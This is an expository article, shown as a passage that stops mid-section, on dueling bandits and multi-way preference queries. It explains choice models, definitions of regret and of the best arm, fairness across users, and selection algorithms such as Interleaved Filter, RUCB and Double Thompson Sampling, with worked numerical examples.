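# Dueling bandits and multi-way preference queries: learning from several comparisons per round

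## What are dueling bandits?

In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm must find the best of several options using only the outcomes of noisy comparisons between them. The name is a variation on "multi-armed bandit", an older problem in statistics and machine learning named after the slot machine. Researchers first applied the idea to search engines, then to clinical treatment and, more recently, to training language models from human preferences, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024).

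### From rewards to comparisons

In the ordinary bandit problem, an algorithm picks one of N options, called arms, in each of T rounds and receives a numerical reward. Arm i has a fixed average reward μ(i), but individual rewards vary around that average, so one high reward is weak evidence that an arm is good. The algorithm has to divide its rounds between exploiting the arm with the highest average reward so far and exploring arms that might be better. Too little exploration can lead the algorithm to settle on a mediocre arm that gave high rewards early by chance, while too much wastes rounds on arms it already has good reason to reject.

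In the dueling version, the algorithm receives no numerical reward. Each round, it picks two arms for a duel and learns only which one won. The outcomes depend on the preference matrix, an N-by-N table whose entry P(i, j) is the probability that arm i beats arm j. One of the two must win, so P(i, j) + P(j, i) = 1, and an arm set against itself has probability 1/2. Ties change little, because giving each arm half a point is equivalent, on average, to tossing a coin, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in their survey of the field, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. The standard setting also assumes that the matrix stays fixed and that no duel influences a later one. The algorithm never sees the matrix and can only estimate P(i, j) from the share of duels that i has won against j.

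### The origin in search evaluation

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted a search engine to learn from its users while they searched. The usual practice was to pay people to judge how relevant each document is to a query, then tune the engine to improve a score computed from those judgments. Yue and Joachims objected that these judgments are expensive and don't reflect who is searching or in what situation. Clicks cost nothing, but they are hard to interpret as scores because users tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not those results are relevant.

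Yue and Joachims proposed comparing rankings by interleaving, a technique from earlier work by Filip Radlinski and colleagues. The search engine merges the results of two rankings into one list, shows the list to a user and counts the clicks. The ranking whose results draw more clicks wins the duel. P(i, j) is then the fraction of users who prefer ranking i to ranking j, and nobody has to rate either ranking. Yue and Joachims tested their learning algorithm on simulated users, who chose between rankings at random with probabilities derived from a web search dataset. The original experiments therefore assumed the reliability of the comparisons without testing it.

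An eye-tracking study supported that assumption. In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked users' eyes across result pages and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgments. Clicks were biased as absolute measures of relevance, but the relative preferences derived from them were reasonably accurate on average. A follow-up by Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that this also held across the results of successive queries, when a user rewords a search. Interleaving later became widely used in industry. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten online experiments in which it was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests, which show each user only one of the two versions and compare averages.

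The argument for comparisons applied beyond clicks from the start. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues), published in the same year as the founding paper, gives the taste of food as an example of a quality with no natural scale. A taster can say that one dish is better than another without being able to say that it deserves a 7. The survey *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* (2018) makes the more general claim that human feedback is often more reliable as pairwise preferences than as absolute values. It cites *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012), which covers two commercial search engines and a retrieval system for scientific literature. Because this evidence comes from search, it does not settle how well a rater compares two long written answers.

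Yue, Broder and colleagues also gave the problem the form that most later work uses. They replaced the founding paper's continuous space of ranking functions with a finite list of arms. Their example was a company installing an internal search engine with a handful of built-in ranking functions, one of which suits the company's documents best.

### Two models of choice

A preference matrix for a hundred arms has 4,950 separate entries, and learning each of them on its own would be slow. Much of the theory therefore assumes some structure behind the matrix. In the Bradley–Terry model every arm i has a positive weight θᵢ, and

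P(i, j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

Suppose that A, B and C are three candidate answers to a question, with weights 4, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability 4/6, or 2/3. The whole preference matrix, with the row arm playing against the column arm, is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would give the same table. The odds also multiply along a chain. A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, so A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C. This is a strong assumption, because real preferences can run in a cycle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of weights can reproduce that. Many papers use utilities uᵢ = ln θᵢ instead of weights, which turns the formula into P(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(uⱼ − uᵢ)), the logistic function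 of the difference in utility.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a multi-way query, in which a rater sees a set S of k arms at once, with k above two. The probability that arm i wins is its share of the total weight in the set:

P(i wins in S) = θᵢ / (sum of θⱼ over all j in S).

When all three answers are compared at once, A wins with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. To produce a ranking, the model picks a winner, removes it, and repeats with the remaining answers. The ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%. This is the most likely of the six possible orders, but the other 62% of rankings put at least one pair in the wrong order. The exact reverse, C, B, A, has probability 1/21, or about 5%.

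Adding C to the set lowered A's chance of winning from 2/3 to 4/7, but A is still twice as likely to win as B. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it means that the odds between two arms do not depend on which other arms are in the set. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, build their algorithms on this property because it lets them pool evidence about A and B from sets with different other members. A ranks above B in three of the six possible orders, and the probabilities of those three add up to 2/3, which matches A's chance of beating B in a duel.

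The model also has a psychological interpretation. Each arm has a fixed utility, which the rater perceives with some random error, and the rater chooses the arm with the highest perceived utility. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this gives exactly the Plackett–Luce model. If the errors are normally distributed, the choice probabilities have no closed form, which partly explains why theorists prefer the Gumbel version.

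*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) uses a different model from Plackett–Luce to extend duel probabilities to larger sets. An arm's chance of winning comes from averaging its duel probabilities against the other members of the set, which is equivalent to drawing one pair from the set at random and reporting the winner of that duel. Applied to the table above, this model gives A a probability of 22/45, or 49%, compared with 57% under Plackett–Luce, and the odds of A over B drop from 2 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. What can be inferred from the winner of a set of three therefore depends on the model, even when the duel probabilities are the same.

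### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the total shortfall, over all rounds, of the arms played compared with the best arm. Without rewards, the shortfall of arm i has to come from the preference matrix, and the usual choice is Δ(i) = P(best, i) − 1/2. If the algorithm plays arms i and j in round t, then

regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of [Δ(i) + Δ(j)].

In search, this corresponds to the fraction of users who would have preferred the best ranking to the ones shown. In the running example, B has a shortfall of 1/6 and C has one of 3/10, so the total shortfall is 7/15 for a duel between B and C and 3/10 for a duel between A and C. A duel of A against itself has no shortfall but provides no new information. Once an algorithm has settled on A as the best option, it plays this duel in every remaining round.

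The example also shows a difficulty that ordinary bandits do not have. The duel between B and C incurs a regret of 7/15 because both arms are worse than A, but the algorithm never observes this regret. The outcome gives direct information only about B against C.

Papers define regret differently. Busa-Fekete and colleagues halve the sum above. For sets of k arms, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, add up the shortfalls of all k, while Akash and colleagues average them, so the two regret figures for the same choices differ by a factor of k. Weak regret counts only the shortfall of the better arm in a duel.

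Sample complexity is the number of rounds an algorithm needs before it can name a good enough arm with a stated confidence. Saha and Gopalan call an arm good enough if it beats the best arm with probability above 1/2 − ε, and they require the algorithm to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3, so B passes because it beats A a third of the time, but C fails because it beats A only a fifth of the time. Every round counts the same, however poor its arms. Sample complexity is therefore the natural measure when an experimenter pays raters by the question, while regret is more natural when real users see the arms the algorithm chooses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues count pairwise comparisons instead of rounds, and the two counts differ when one round yields several comparisons.

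On either measure, close contests are the hardest to settle. Yue and colleagues showed that telling two arms apart takes on the order of log(TN) / Δ² duels, where Δ is the distance of their duel probability from 1/2. By that rule, separating A from B takes roughly three times as many duels as separating A from C.

### Posterior, Thompson sampling and context

Many algorithms represent what they have learned as a posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown weights or preferences after combining a starting assumption with the feedback so far. If the unknown is the probability that A beats B, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after A wins w duels and loses l, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and l + 1. Its mean is (w + 1) / (w + l + 2). If A wins 7 of 10 duels, the mean is 8/12, or 2/3. If A wins 700 of 1,000, the mean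 is close to 0.70 and the distribution is much narrower.

Thompson sampling draws one set of values from the posterior and plays the arm that is best under that draw. It therefore picks each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. In a three-arm example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it plays the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It still tries the third arm fairly often because that arm might be better than the first, but it almost never plays the second. A duel needs two arms, so dueling algorithms have to adapt the rule, for instance by drawing twice.

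Context is information that comes with a round and changes which arm is best, such as a user's query or the prompt given to a language model. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added context to the dueling setting. Because the weights 4, 2 and 1 may change from one prompt to the next, the algorithm looks for a good policy, which is a rule that picks an arm for each context. To use what the algorithm learns in one context in others, papers often describe each arm in its context by d numerical features, and the algorithm learns how much each feature counts.

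### Several comparisons in one round

An algorithm can get more than one comparison from a round in three ways, and results about one way may not hold for the others.

The learner can show a rater a single set of arms and ask for the winner. If the rater sees A, B and C and picks A, the answer implies that A beat both B and C, but not how B compares with C. A set of k arms therefore yields k − 1 implied results. Researchers call this setting multi-dueling or battling bandits. Winner feedback typically comes from a click on one item in a list of recommendations.

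The learner can also show a single set of arms and ask for a ranking. Top-m feedback orders the best m arms in a set of k. With m = 1 it reduces to winner feedback, and with m = k it is a full ranking. For a set of ten arms, a winner implies 9 pairwise results, a top three implies 24, and a full ranking implies 45. Rank-breaking splits a ranking into these pairs and treats each as a separate duel. This is convenient, but the 45 results from a full ranking all come from one judgment and are not independent.

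The algorithm can also send out many separate pairs at once. In the setting of *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022), it commits to a batch of duels, raters or users carry them out in parallel, and the results arrive only when the batch is complete. Both the number of batches and the total number of duels are limited. The pairs need not share any arms, and the algorithm may show the same pair to fifty people. Because each duel is judged separately, the results can contradict one another, which cannot happen within a single ranking. If three raters independently judge A against B, B against C and A against C, their judgments form a cycle with probability 8/45, or about 18%, even though the weights 4, 2 and 1 rank A above B and B above C.

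Some designs combine these arrangements. In the design by Sui and colleagues, the algorithm chooses a set of k arms, as in a multi-way query, and then observes duels between some or all of the pairs in that set.

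## Which option counts as best?

Regret compares every arm with the best one, but there may be no arm that beats every other arm in pairwise comparisons. Reasonable definitions of "best" can also yield different arms from the same preference matrix.

### Preferences that run in a cycle

Pooling users' answers can produce a cycle even when each user ranks the arms consistently. Suppose that 40% of users rank three arms X, Y, Z from best to worst, 20% rank them Y, Z, X, and 40% rank them Z, X, Y. If each duel goes to a random user, X beats Y with probability 0.8, Y beats Z with probability 0.6, and Z beats X with probability 0.6. Whichever arm the algorithm chooses, most users would prefer one of the other two.

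Dudík and colleagues checked how often a single arm beats every other arm in search evaluation. They drew random subsets from the 136 ranking functions in a Microsoft dataset and simulated the clicks of users seeking general information on a broad topic. The chance that a subset had such an arm dropped rapidly as the subset grew. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, found no such arm in the Microsoft search data they used.

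### Four kinds of winner

A **Condorcet winner** is an arm i that beats every other arm in a duel more often than not:

P(i, j) > 1/2 for every j ≠ i.

There is at most one, and the cycle above has none.

A **Copeland winner** beats the largest number of other arms. Its score is

c(i) = number of arms j with P(i, j) > 1/2.

Some arm always has the highest score, but ties are common. In the cycle, all three arms have a score of 1.

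A **Borda winner** has the highest chance of beating an opponent picked at random from the other arms:

b(i) = (sum of P(i, j) over all j ≠ i) / (N − 1).

This winner also always exists, though two arms can tie. In the cycle, X scores 0.6, Z scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.4, so X wins.

A **von Neumann winner** is a lottery over arms instead of a single arm. It gives each arm i a probability w(i), chosen so that the lottery at least breaks even against every opponent:

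sum of w(i) P(i, j) over all i ≥ 1/2 for every j.

Dudík and colleagues, who introduced the idea, treat a duel as a game in which two players each choose an arm and one player's gain is the other's loss. The game is symmetric, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery over the arms at least breaks even. In the cycle, this lottery picks X and Y with probability 0.2 each and Z with probability 0.6. Z gets the largest share because it is the only arm that beats X. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

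The von Neumann winner has the advantage that duplicate arms do not affect it, whereas they can change the Copeland and Borda winners. If one identical copy of Z is added to the cycle, Y beats two arms and becomes the only Copeland winner. With four copies of Z in total, Y also becomes the Borda winner, with a score of 0.52. The von Neumann winner only splits Z's probability of 0.6 among the copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this important when the arms are policies, because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically.

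A lottery is awkward for anyone who has to ship one product, but in practice it may involve few arms. Among more than a million preference matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from the search data, no von Neumann winner used more than five arms, and the vast majority used one or three. More than 99.9% of these von Neumann winners included at least one Copeland winner, but that isn't guaranteed. In a five-arm example from the same paper, the fourth arm is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, yet the von Neumann winner gives it zero probability and gives each of the first three arms a probability of one third.

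### When the Condorcet and Borda winners differ

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, another arm may have a higher average win rate. In the following matrix, A narrowly beats every other arm, while B narrowly loses to A and easily beats the rest.

| | A | B | C | D | Arms beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.51 |
| **B** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.76 |
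| **C** | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| **D** | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |

A is the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winner. B is the Borda winner, with an average win probability of (0.49 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.76.

Jamieson and colleagues use a more extreme version of this example, with T-shirt designs as the arms, to argue that B should win, partly because the Borda winner is less sensitive to errors in the estimated matrix. A is the Condorcet winner by three margins of 0.01, and each margin needs about 10,000 duels to reach twice its standard error. The gap in Borda scores is about 0.25, which reaches the same threshold after roughly 30 duels per arm against random opponents.

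The argument for A is that users choosing between A and B prefer A. B's lead also depends entirely on C and D. Without them, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.49, so anyone who can add weak arms can change the Borda winner. I find neither argument decisive in general.

The Borda score makes most sense when the other arms are a fair sample of what the winner will compete with, and the Condorcet criterion when the weak arms are on the list only by accident.

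### Assumptions that remove the conflict

Much of the theory avoids the choice by assuming that preferences are orderly. In the table, i ranks above j and j above l, and Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − 1/2 is the margin by which i beats j. The last column shows what each assumption allows if i beats j and j beats l with probability 2/3 each.

| Assumption | Condition | Chance that i beats l |
|---|---|---|
| Total order | Δ(i, l) > 0 | above 1/2 |
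| Relaxed stochastic transitivity | γ Δ(i, l) ≥ the larger of Δ(i, j) and Δ(j, l), for some γ ≥ 1 | at least 7/12 if γ = 2 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | the same with γ = 1 | at least 2/3 |
| Strong transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality | also Δ(i, l) ≤ Δ(i, j) + Δ(j, l) | 2/3 to 5/6 |
| Bradley–Terry model | the odds multiply | exactly 4/5 |

A total order rules out cycles, so the top arm is the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winner. The Borda winner can still be a different arm, as in the four-arm example, which has the total order A, B, C, D.

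Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that a higher-ranked arm also has a higher Borda score, because it does at least as well as any lower-ranked arm against every third arm. The four-arm example violates this condition because A beats C by 0.01, while B, which ranks below A, beats C by 0.4. Relaxed transitivity permits the example, but only with γ of at least 40. The triangle inequality also permits it, because it only limits how large a margin can be. For example, A's margin over C can't exceed A's margin over B plus B's margin over C.

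The strictest assumption is that every arm i has a utility uᵢ and that P(i, j) is an increasing function of uᵢ − uⱼ. This implies strong transitivity, so all four definitions agree. It rules out any arm that does unusually well against one rival, as a sports team with an awkward style of play might. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that sports results need not reflect a true ranking, since the win probabilities are the basic facts and people derive any ranking from them. They add that cycles and other violations of transitivity are common in many applications.

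### Strong and weak regret

After defining the winner, one must still decide how to measure regret when the algorithm plays other arms. Weak regret counts only how far the better of the two arms played falls short of the winner, while strong regret, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues define it, counts only the worse arm's shortfall. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) uses a simpler version that ignores the size of the shortfall. In each round, strong regret is 1 unless both arms are the Condorcet winner, and weak regret is 1 unless at least one of them is.

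Weak regret suits a food delivery app that recommends two restaurants, because a customer whose favourite is on the screen is no worse off for seeing another beside it. Strong regret suits interleaved search, because a poor ranking contributes results to the page even when the best ranking supplies the rest.

In the worst case, strong regret grows at least in proportion to N log T, but Chen and Frazier proved that the expected weak regret of their algorithm stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. This is possible because an algorithm can keep the best arm in one slot and test other arms in the second without adding weak regret. The limit can still be very large when contests are close. For the four-arm example, their formula gives an upper bound of about 1.03 million rounds, though actual regret may be lower.

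*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses one search routine for three goals, but the algorithm's behaviour depends on the goal. To identify the best arm, it stops once the result reaches a set confidence level. To limit weak regret, it uses its current champion in later duels. To limit strong regret, it alternates between further searches and rounds that compare the champion with itself.

The choice of winner also changes what regret measures. With A as the best arm in the four-arm example, B, C and D all have a shortfall of 0.01, so B and D have the same Condorcet regret even though B beats D nine times out of ten. Borda regret is the best Borda score minus the average score of the two arms played. Playing A against itself adds about 0.25 to Borda regret per round, and playing D against itself adds about 0.43.

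### Why Borda regret is harder to minimise

User preferences can shift over time, for example with the hour of the day. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, allow a different preference matrix in every round and define the best arm as the one with the highest total Borda score. They proved that any algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as N^(1/3) T^(2/3) for N arms and T rounds, and they gave an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. For the Condorcet winner, Akash and colleagues report a rate of √(NT). With ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is about 21,500 at the Borda rate and 3,200 at the Condorcet rate.

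The proof of the lower bound explains the gap. It uses a problem in which half of the arms are good and half are bad. Arms in the same half are evenly matched, and good arms beat bad arms with probability 0.9. The exception is one good arm that beats bad arms with probability 0.9 + ε, which makes it the Borda winner.

Duels between good arms cost almost nothing, but they always come out at 50–50 and cannot reveal the special arm. The algorithm has to play good arms against bad ones, and each such duel costs about 0.2. Finding the special arm takes on the order of N/ε² of these duels, so the search costs on the order of N/ε². Settling for another good arm costs on the order of ε per round, or εT in total. The hardest value of ε makes the two costs equal:

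N/ε² = εT, so ε = (N/T)^(1/3) and regret is on the order of N^(1/3) T^(2/3).

In an ordinary bandit problem, the algorithm can learn about a nearly optimal arm by playing it, which adds only ε regret each time. The search then adds N/ε regret in total instead of N/ε², and the same calculation gives √(NT).

The matrix in this proof never changes, so the difficulty does not come from shifting preferences. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also proves a lower bound that grows like T^(2/3) for fixed preferences, in a model where d features describe the comparisons. Shifting preferences do, however, make the Condorcet winner harder to justify. The √(NT) result of Akash and colleagues assumes that one arm remains the Condorcet winner in every round, and Saha and colleagues object that this assumption defeats the purpose of letting preferences change. The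 slower rate is therefore partly a result of choosing a goal that still makes sense when no arm remains the Condorcet winner throughout.

### Raters who disagree

A pooled preference matrix can also hide which users are poorly served. Suppose the four-arm matrix describes a population in which 51% of users rank A first and the other 49% rank it last. A is still the Condorcet winner, but choosing it gives almost half of the users their least preferred option, while B would be the first or second choice of at least 80%. The same matrix could also describe users who all have the same mild, noisy preferences, in which case choosing A would leave no user much worse off. Distinguishing these cases requires separate data on each user.

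Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, keep a separate preference matrix for every user. Their examples are a restaurant's discounted dish of the week and the music in a shared workplace, where one decision affects everybody. They assume that each user has a personal Condorcet winner, and they score arm i for user u as

s(u, i) = 2 × the probability that u prefers i to u's own winner.

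A user's favourite arm scores 1, and an arm that never beats it scores 0. The algorithm may choose arms at random according to a probability distribution, and a user's utility is the average score under that distribution. The goal is to maximise Nash social welfare, the product of all users' utilities, which is zero if any user's utility is zero.

Suppose that seven users want jazz and three want rock, and that each user gives their own choice a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. Playing jazz every day maximises the sum of utilities, at 7. If jazz plays with probability q, the product of the users' expected utilities is q⁷(1 − q)³, which is largest at q = 0.7. Rock then plays on 30% of days, and the expected sum falls to 5.8.

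In simulations with ten users and ten arms, one of Ahmed and Ghasemi's algorithms raised the utility of the worst-off user by about 50% compared with the better of two algorithms that maximised the sum of users' utilities. Average utility was about 3% lower. They also used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, whom they grouped into five or ten clusters, treating each cluster as one user. Their algorithms had the lowest regret, but regret was measured on the objective they were designed to maximise. With ten clusters, picking a cluster at random and serving its favourite was slightly fairer to the worst-off.

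The fair objective is also slow to learn. Ahmed and Ghasemi proved a lower bound on regret that grows like T^(2/3). The reason is much the same as for Borda regret. To learn how a user scores other arms, the algorithm has to play that user's favourite, which may be worthless to everyone else.

There is still a reasonable case for majority rule. If a decision has to be made once, without a lottery, jazz and rock both have a product of zero even when nine users out of ten want jazz, so Nash social welfare gives no reason to prefer it. A majority criterion would choose jazz, and no rival could defeat that choice in a vote. Majority rule also needs much less data, because each duel takes only one answer from a random user, whereas Ahmed and Ghasemi's method requires every user to judge every pair.

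The scores are also questionable because they reflect consistency as well as strength of feeling. A user who only slightly prefers jazz to rock but reliably chooses it gives rock a score of 0, while a user who cares a great deal but answers erratically may give it 0.8. The product therefore gives most protection to the users whose answers are most consistent. In the sushi experiment, each cluster also counts once regardless of its size, so the result depends on how the experimenter groups people.

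Majority rule also has a weakness when the same decision recurs, because the same three people can lose every day. A lottery or a rota is practical for workplace music, where it gives the minority a regular turn but lowers total utility by 1.2. It is much less practical for a choice that lasts for years, such as which search engine a company installs.

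## How does an algorithm choose a pair to compare?

Comparing every pair of arms equally often would waste most duels. With 100 arms, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the best arm. A good selection rule concentrates on duels that could still change which arm looks best. It must also determine when to start playing the best arm against itself, which adds no regret but provides no information.

Unless stated otherwise, the algorithms below assume that there is a Condorcet winner.

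### Elimination

Interleaved Filter, the algorithm that Yue and colleagues proposed for a finite list of arms, keeps one arm as a candidate and plays it against all the remaining arms in turn. An arm drops out when it is confidently worse than the candidate. If an arm is confidently better, it becomes the new candidate, the old one drops out and the duels start afresh. After n duels between two arms, a result counts as confident when the win rate differs from 1/2 by more than

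√(ln(TN²) / n).

The last remaining arm plays itself until round T.

Playing all the matches side by side prevents long contests between poor arms. Suppose there are four arms and a million rounds, two of the arms each lose to the best arm with probability 0.9, and one of these two beats the other with probability 0.51. A knockout tournament that paired these two would need about 166,000 duels to separate them at this confidence level, and each duel would add 0.8 to regret. If one of them is the candidate in Interleaved Filter, the algorithm also compares it with the best arm over the same period and eliminates it after about 100 duels.

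If each new candidate is equally likely to be any of the better arms, the number of candidates grows only like ln N, which is about seven for 500 arms. Each candidate may still have to play almost every other arm, so the total is on the order of N log N matches. Yue and colleagues reduced this to the order of N by pruning. When a candidate loses, the algorithm also removes every arm that is behind the candidate at that moment, even if their comparison has not yet reached the required confidence.

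Pruning is safe under strong stochastic transitivity. An arm better than the new candidate should beat the old candidate by at least as much as the new candidate does, so it is unlikely to be behind. Without that assumption, pruning can remove the best arm. In the four-arm matrix from the previous section, A beats every rival with probability 0.51, while B beats C and D with probability 0.9. If C is the candidate, B defeats it after about 100 duels, when A has roughly a 38% chance of being behind C. If A is behind, the algorithm discards it, even though it is the Condorcet winner.

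*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) replaced the candidate with an average opponent. In each round, the algorithm takes the arm with the fewest recorded duels and plays it against a random remaining arm. An arm's score is the share of these duels it has won. Once the gap between the highest and lowest scores is large enough, the algorithm removes the arm with the lowest score and deletes all duels against it from the other arms' records.

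*Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the algorithm removes only the worst arm. Arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.55 and arm 3 with probability 0.8, while arm 2 beats arm 3 with probability 0.95. Counting 1/2 for an arm against itself, the average scores are 0.617 for arm 1, 0.633 for arm 2 and 0.25 for arm 3. An algorithm that kept only the top scorer would discard arm 1, the best arm. Removing arm 3 is safe. Arm 2's frequent wins over arm 3 then no longer count in its favour, and arm 1 leads arm 2 by 0.525 to 0.475.

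Beat the Mean works under relaxed transitivity, but the user has to supply γ, which measures how far preferences depart from strong transitivity. The gap needed to remove an arm grows with γ². Yue and Joachims estimated γ at 1.5 for six ranking functions in a search engine for scientific preprints. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, needed larger values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 for sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers. The regret bound contains γ⁷, which is about 63,000 even for the smallest set. In the four-arm matrix, where γ is at least 40, the algorithm could not remove any arm until each had played more than a billion duels. Underestimating γ avoids the delay, but the algorithm may then choose the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner.

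### Tournaments and repeatable runs

*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* returns to tournaments, in a form that limits the number of duels. It starts from any arm and adds the others in blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on. With eight arms, arm 1 first plays arm 2. The survivor plays the winner of arms 3 and 4, and the survivor of that match plays the winner of a knockout among arms 5 to 8. The true winner only has to win its own matches. The other arms may form cycles or knock one another out by mistake without affecting the result, so the method doesn't need transitivity.

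The search takes on the order of

N [ln(1/δ) + ln(1/Δ)] / Δ²

duels, where δ is the allowed chance of error and Δ is the smallest margin between any two arms. Larger blocks receive a larger share of the allowed error, which keeps the total proportional to N. An algorithm can continue from this search to keep weak regret on the order of N as well. An earlier method that pursued both goals needed N log N for each and assumed a total order.

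In ordinary bandits, identifying the best arm first and then committing to it cannot achieve the lowest possible regret. Dueling bandits penalize this approach less when measured by weak regret, because comparisons that include the best arm add no regret. Yue and colleagues' objection to tournaments still partly applies, though. Since Δ covers every pair, two poor arms with a margin of 0.01 can inflate the bound even if the best arm beats both easily. A variant given a lower bound on the best arm's margins can stop such matches early.

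Also in 2026, Deb and colleagues studied whether a second run of an algorithm would make the same comparisons. A few different outcomes early on can change which pairs an adaptive algorithm chooses later. This matters when the comparisons become a dataset, such as one for training a reward model. They call an algorithm ρ-replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, two runs choose the same ordered pair in every round. The two runs share the algorithm's random seed, but the outcomes of their duels are independent.

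Some algorithms modify Beat the Mean by rounding the scores to a grid with a random offset shared between runs. If two runs estimate the same score at 0.612 and 0.618 and the grid spacing is 0.05, the rounded values differ with probability 12%. The two runs therefore usually make the same decision about which arm to remove.

Replicability raises the regret bound substantially. Under strong transitivity, the bound grows like N²/ρ² times the sum of 1/Δ(i) over the arms that are not best, where Δ(i) is the shortfall of arm i. Under relaxed transitivity, N⁴ replaces N². Halving ρ therefore quadruples the bound in both cases. It is not known whether the N⁴ can be avoided. In experiments on synthetic and language-model preferences, repeated runs of ordinary algorithms diverged early, while the replicable algorithms kept the share of identical runs near the target.

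### Optimism

Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean need the number of rounds T in advance. They explore until the chance of having picked the wrong arm is about 1/T, so that a mistake lasting T rounds adds only a constant to expected regret. In practice T is hard to guess. If the guess is too large, the algorithm explores for too long, and if the guess is too small, it may run out of rounds before it finds the best arm.

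RUCB, short for Relative Upper Confidence Bound, does not need T. For every pair it computes the highest win probability that is still plausible after t rounds,

U(i, j) = (wins of i over j) / n + √(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of duels between i and j, and α sets the size of the bonus. It then chooses two arms:

1. The champion is a random arm among those with U(i, j) of at least 1/2 against every rival j. If there is no such arm, the algorithm picks any arm at random.
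2. The challenger is the arm with the highest U against the champion. The champion's value against itself is exactly 1/2.

Suppose that A, B and C have each met 40 times, so t = 120, and that α = 0.51. The bonus is √(0.51 × ln 120 / 40), or about 0.25. C has beaten A 8 times, B has beaten A 13 times, and B has beaten C 27 times. The upper bounds for the row arm against the column arm are:

| | A | B | C |
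|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| **B** | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| **C** | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

C cannot be the champion because its bound against A is below 1/2, but A and B are both still possible. If A is the champion, the bounds against it are 0.57 for B, 0.50 for A itself and 0.45 for C, so the next duel is A against B. If B is the champion, A has the highest bound against it, so the duel is again A against B.

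If B keeps winning about a third of these duels, its bound against A falls below 1/2 after roughly 50 more duels. A is then the only possible champion and no challenger's bound against it reaches 1/2, so the algorithm compares A with itself. The bonus keeps growing slowly with ln t, so B's bound occasionally climbs back to 1/2 and the algorithm tests B again.

Without the bonus, the algorithm would rely on win rates alone and might never choose A again if A lost its first three duels against B, which happens with probability 1/27. The challenger has its own rule because an algorithm that chose both arms by the first rule could pick A twice while B was still a serious rival, and a duel of A against itself would not show whether A is better than B.

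RUCB assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, which is a weaker assumption than a total order. Zoghi and colleagues examined random subsets of their 64 rankers and found that the chance of a Condorcet winner stayed above 97% at every subset size, while the chance of a total order fell rapidly as the subsets grew. However, Dudík and colleagues' results for broader searches showed that RUCB's assumption does not always hold.

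### Posterior draws

Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu (2016) introduced in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, replaces most of this optimism with random draws. Researchers later used it to choose between language model answers. The algorithm keeps a Beta posterior for every pair. With the same record as in the RUCB example, the posteriors are:

- Beta(28, 14) for A beating B
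- Beta(33, 9) for A beating C
- Beta(28, 14) for B beating C

To choose the first arm, the algorithm uses upper bounds like those of RUCB to count how many rivals each arm might beat, and keeps only the arms with the highest count. It then draws one probability for each pair and chooses the remaining arm that beats the most rivals in that draw. Suppose A and B might each beat two rivals, but C at most one, so C is ruled out. If the draws are 0.61 for A over B, 0.80 for A over C and 0.70 for B over C, A beats two rivals and B beats one, so A is the first arm.

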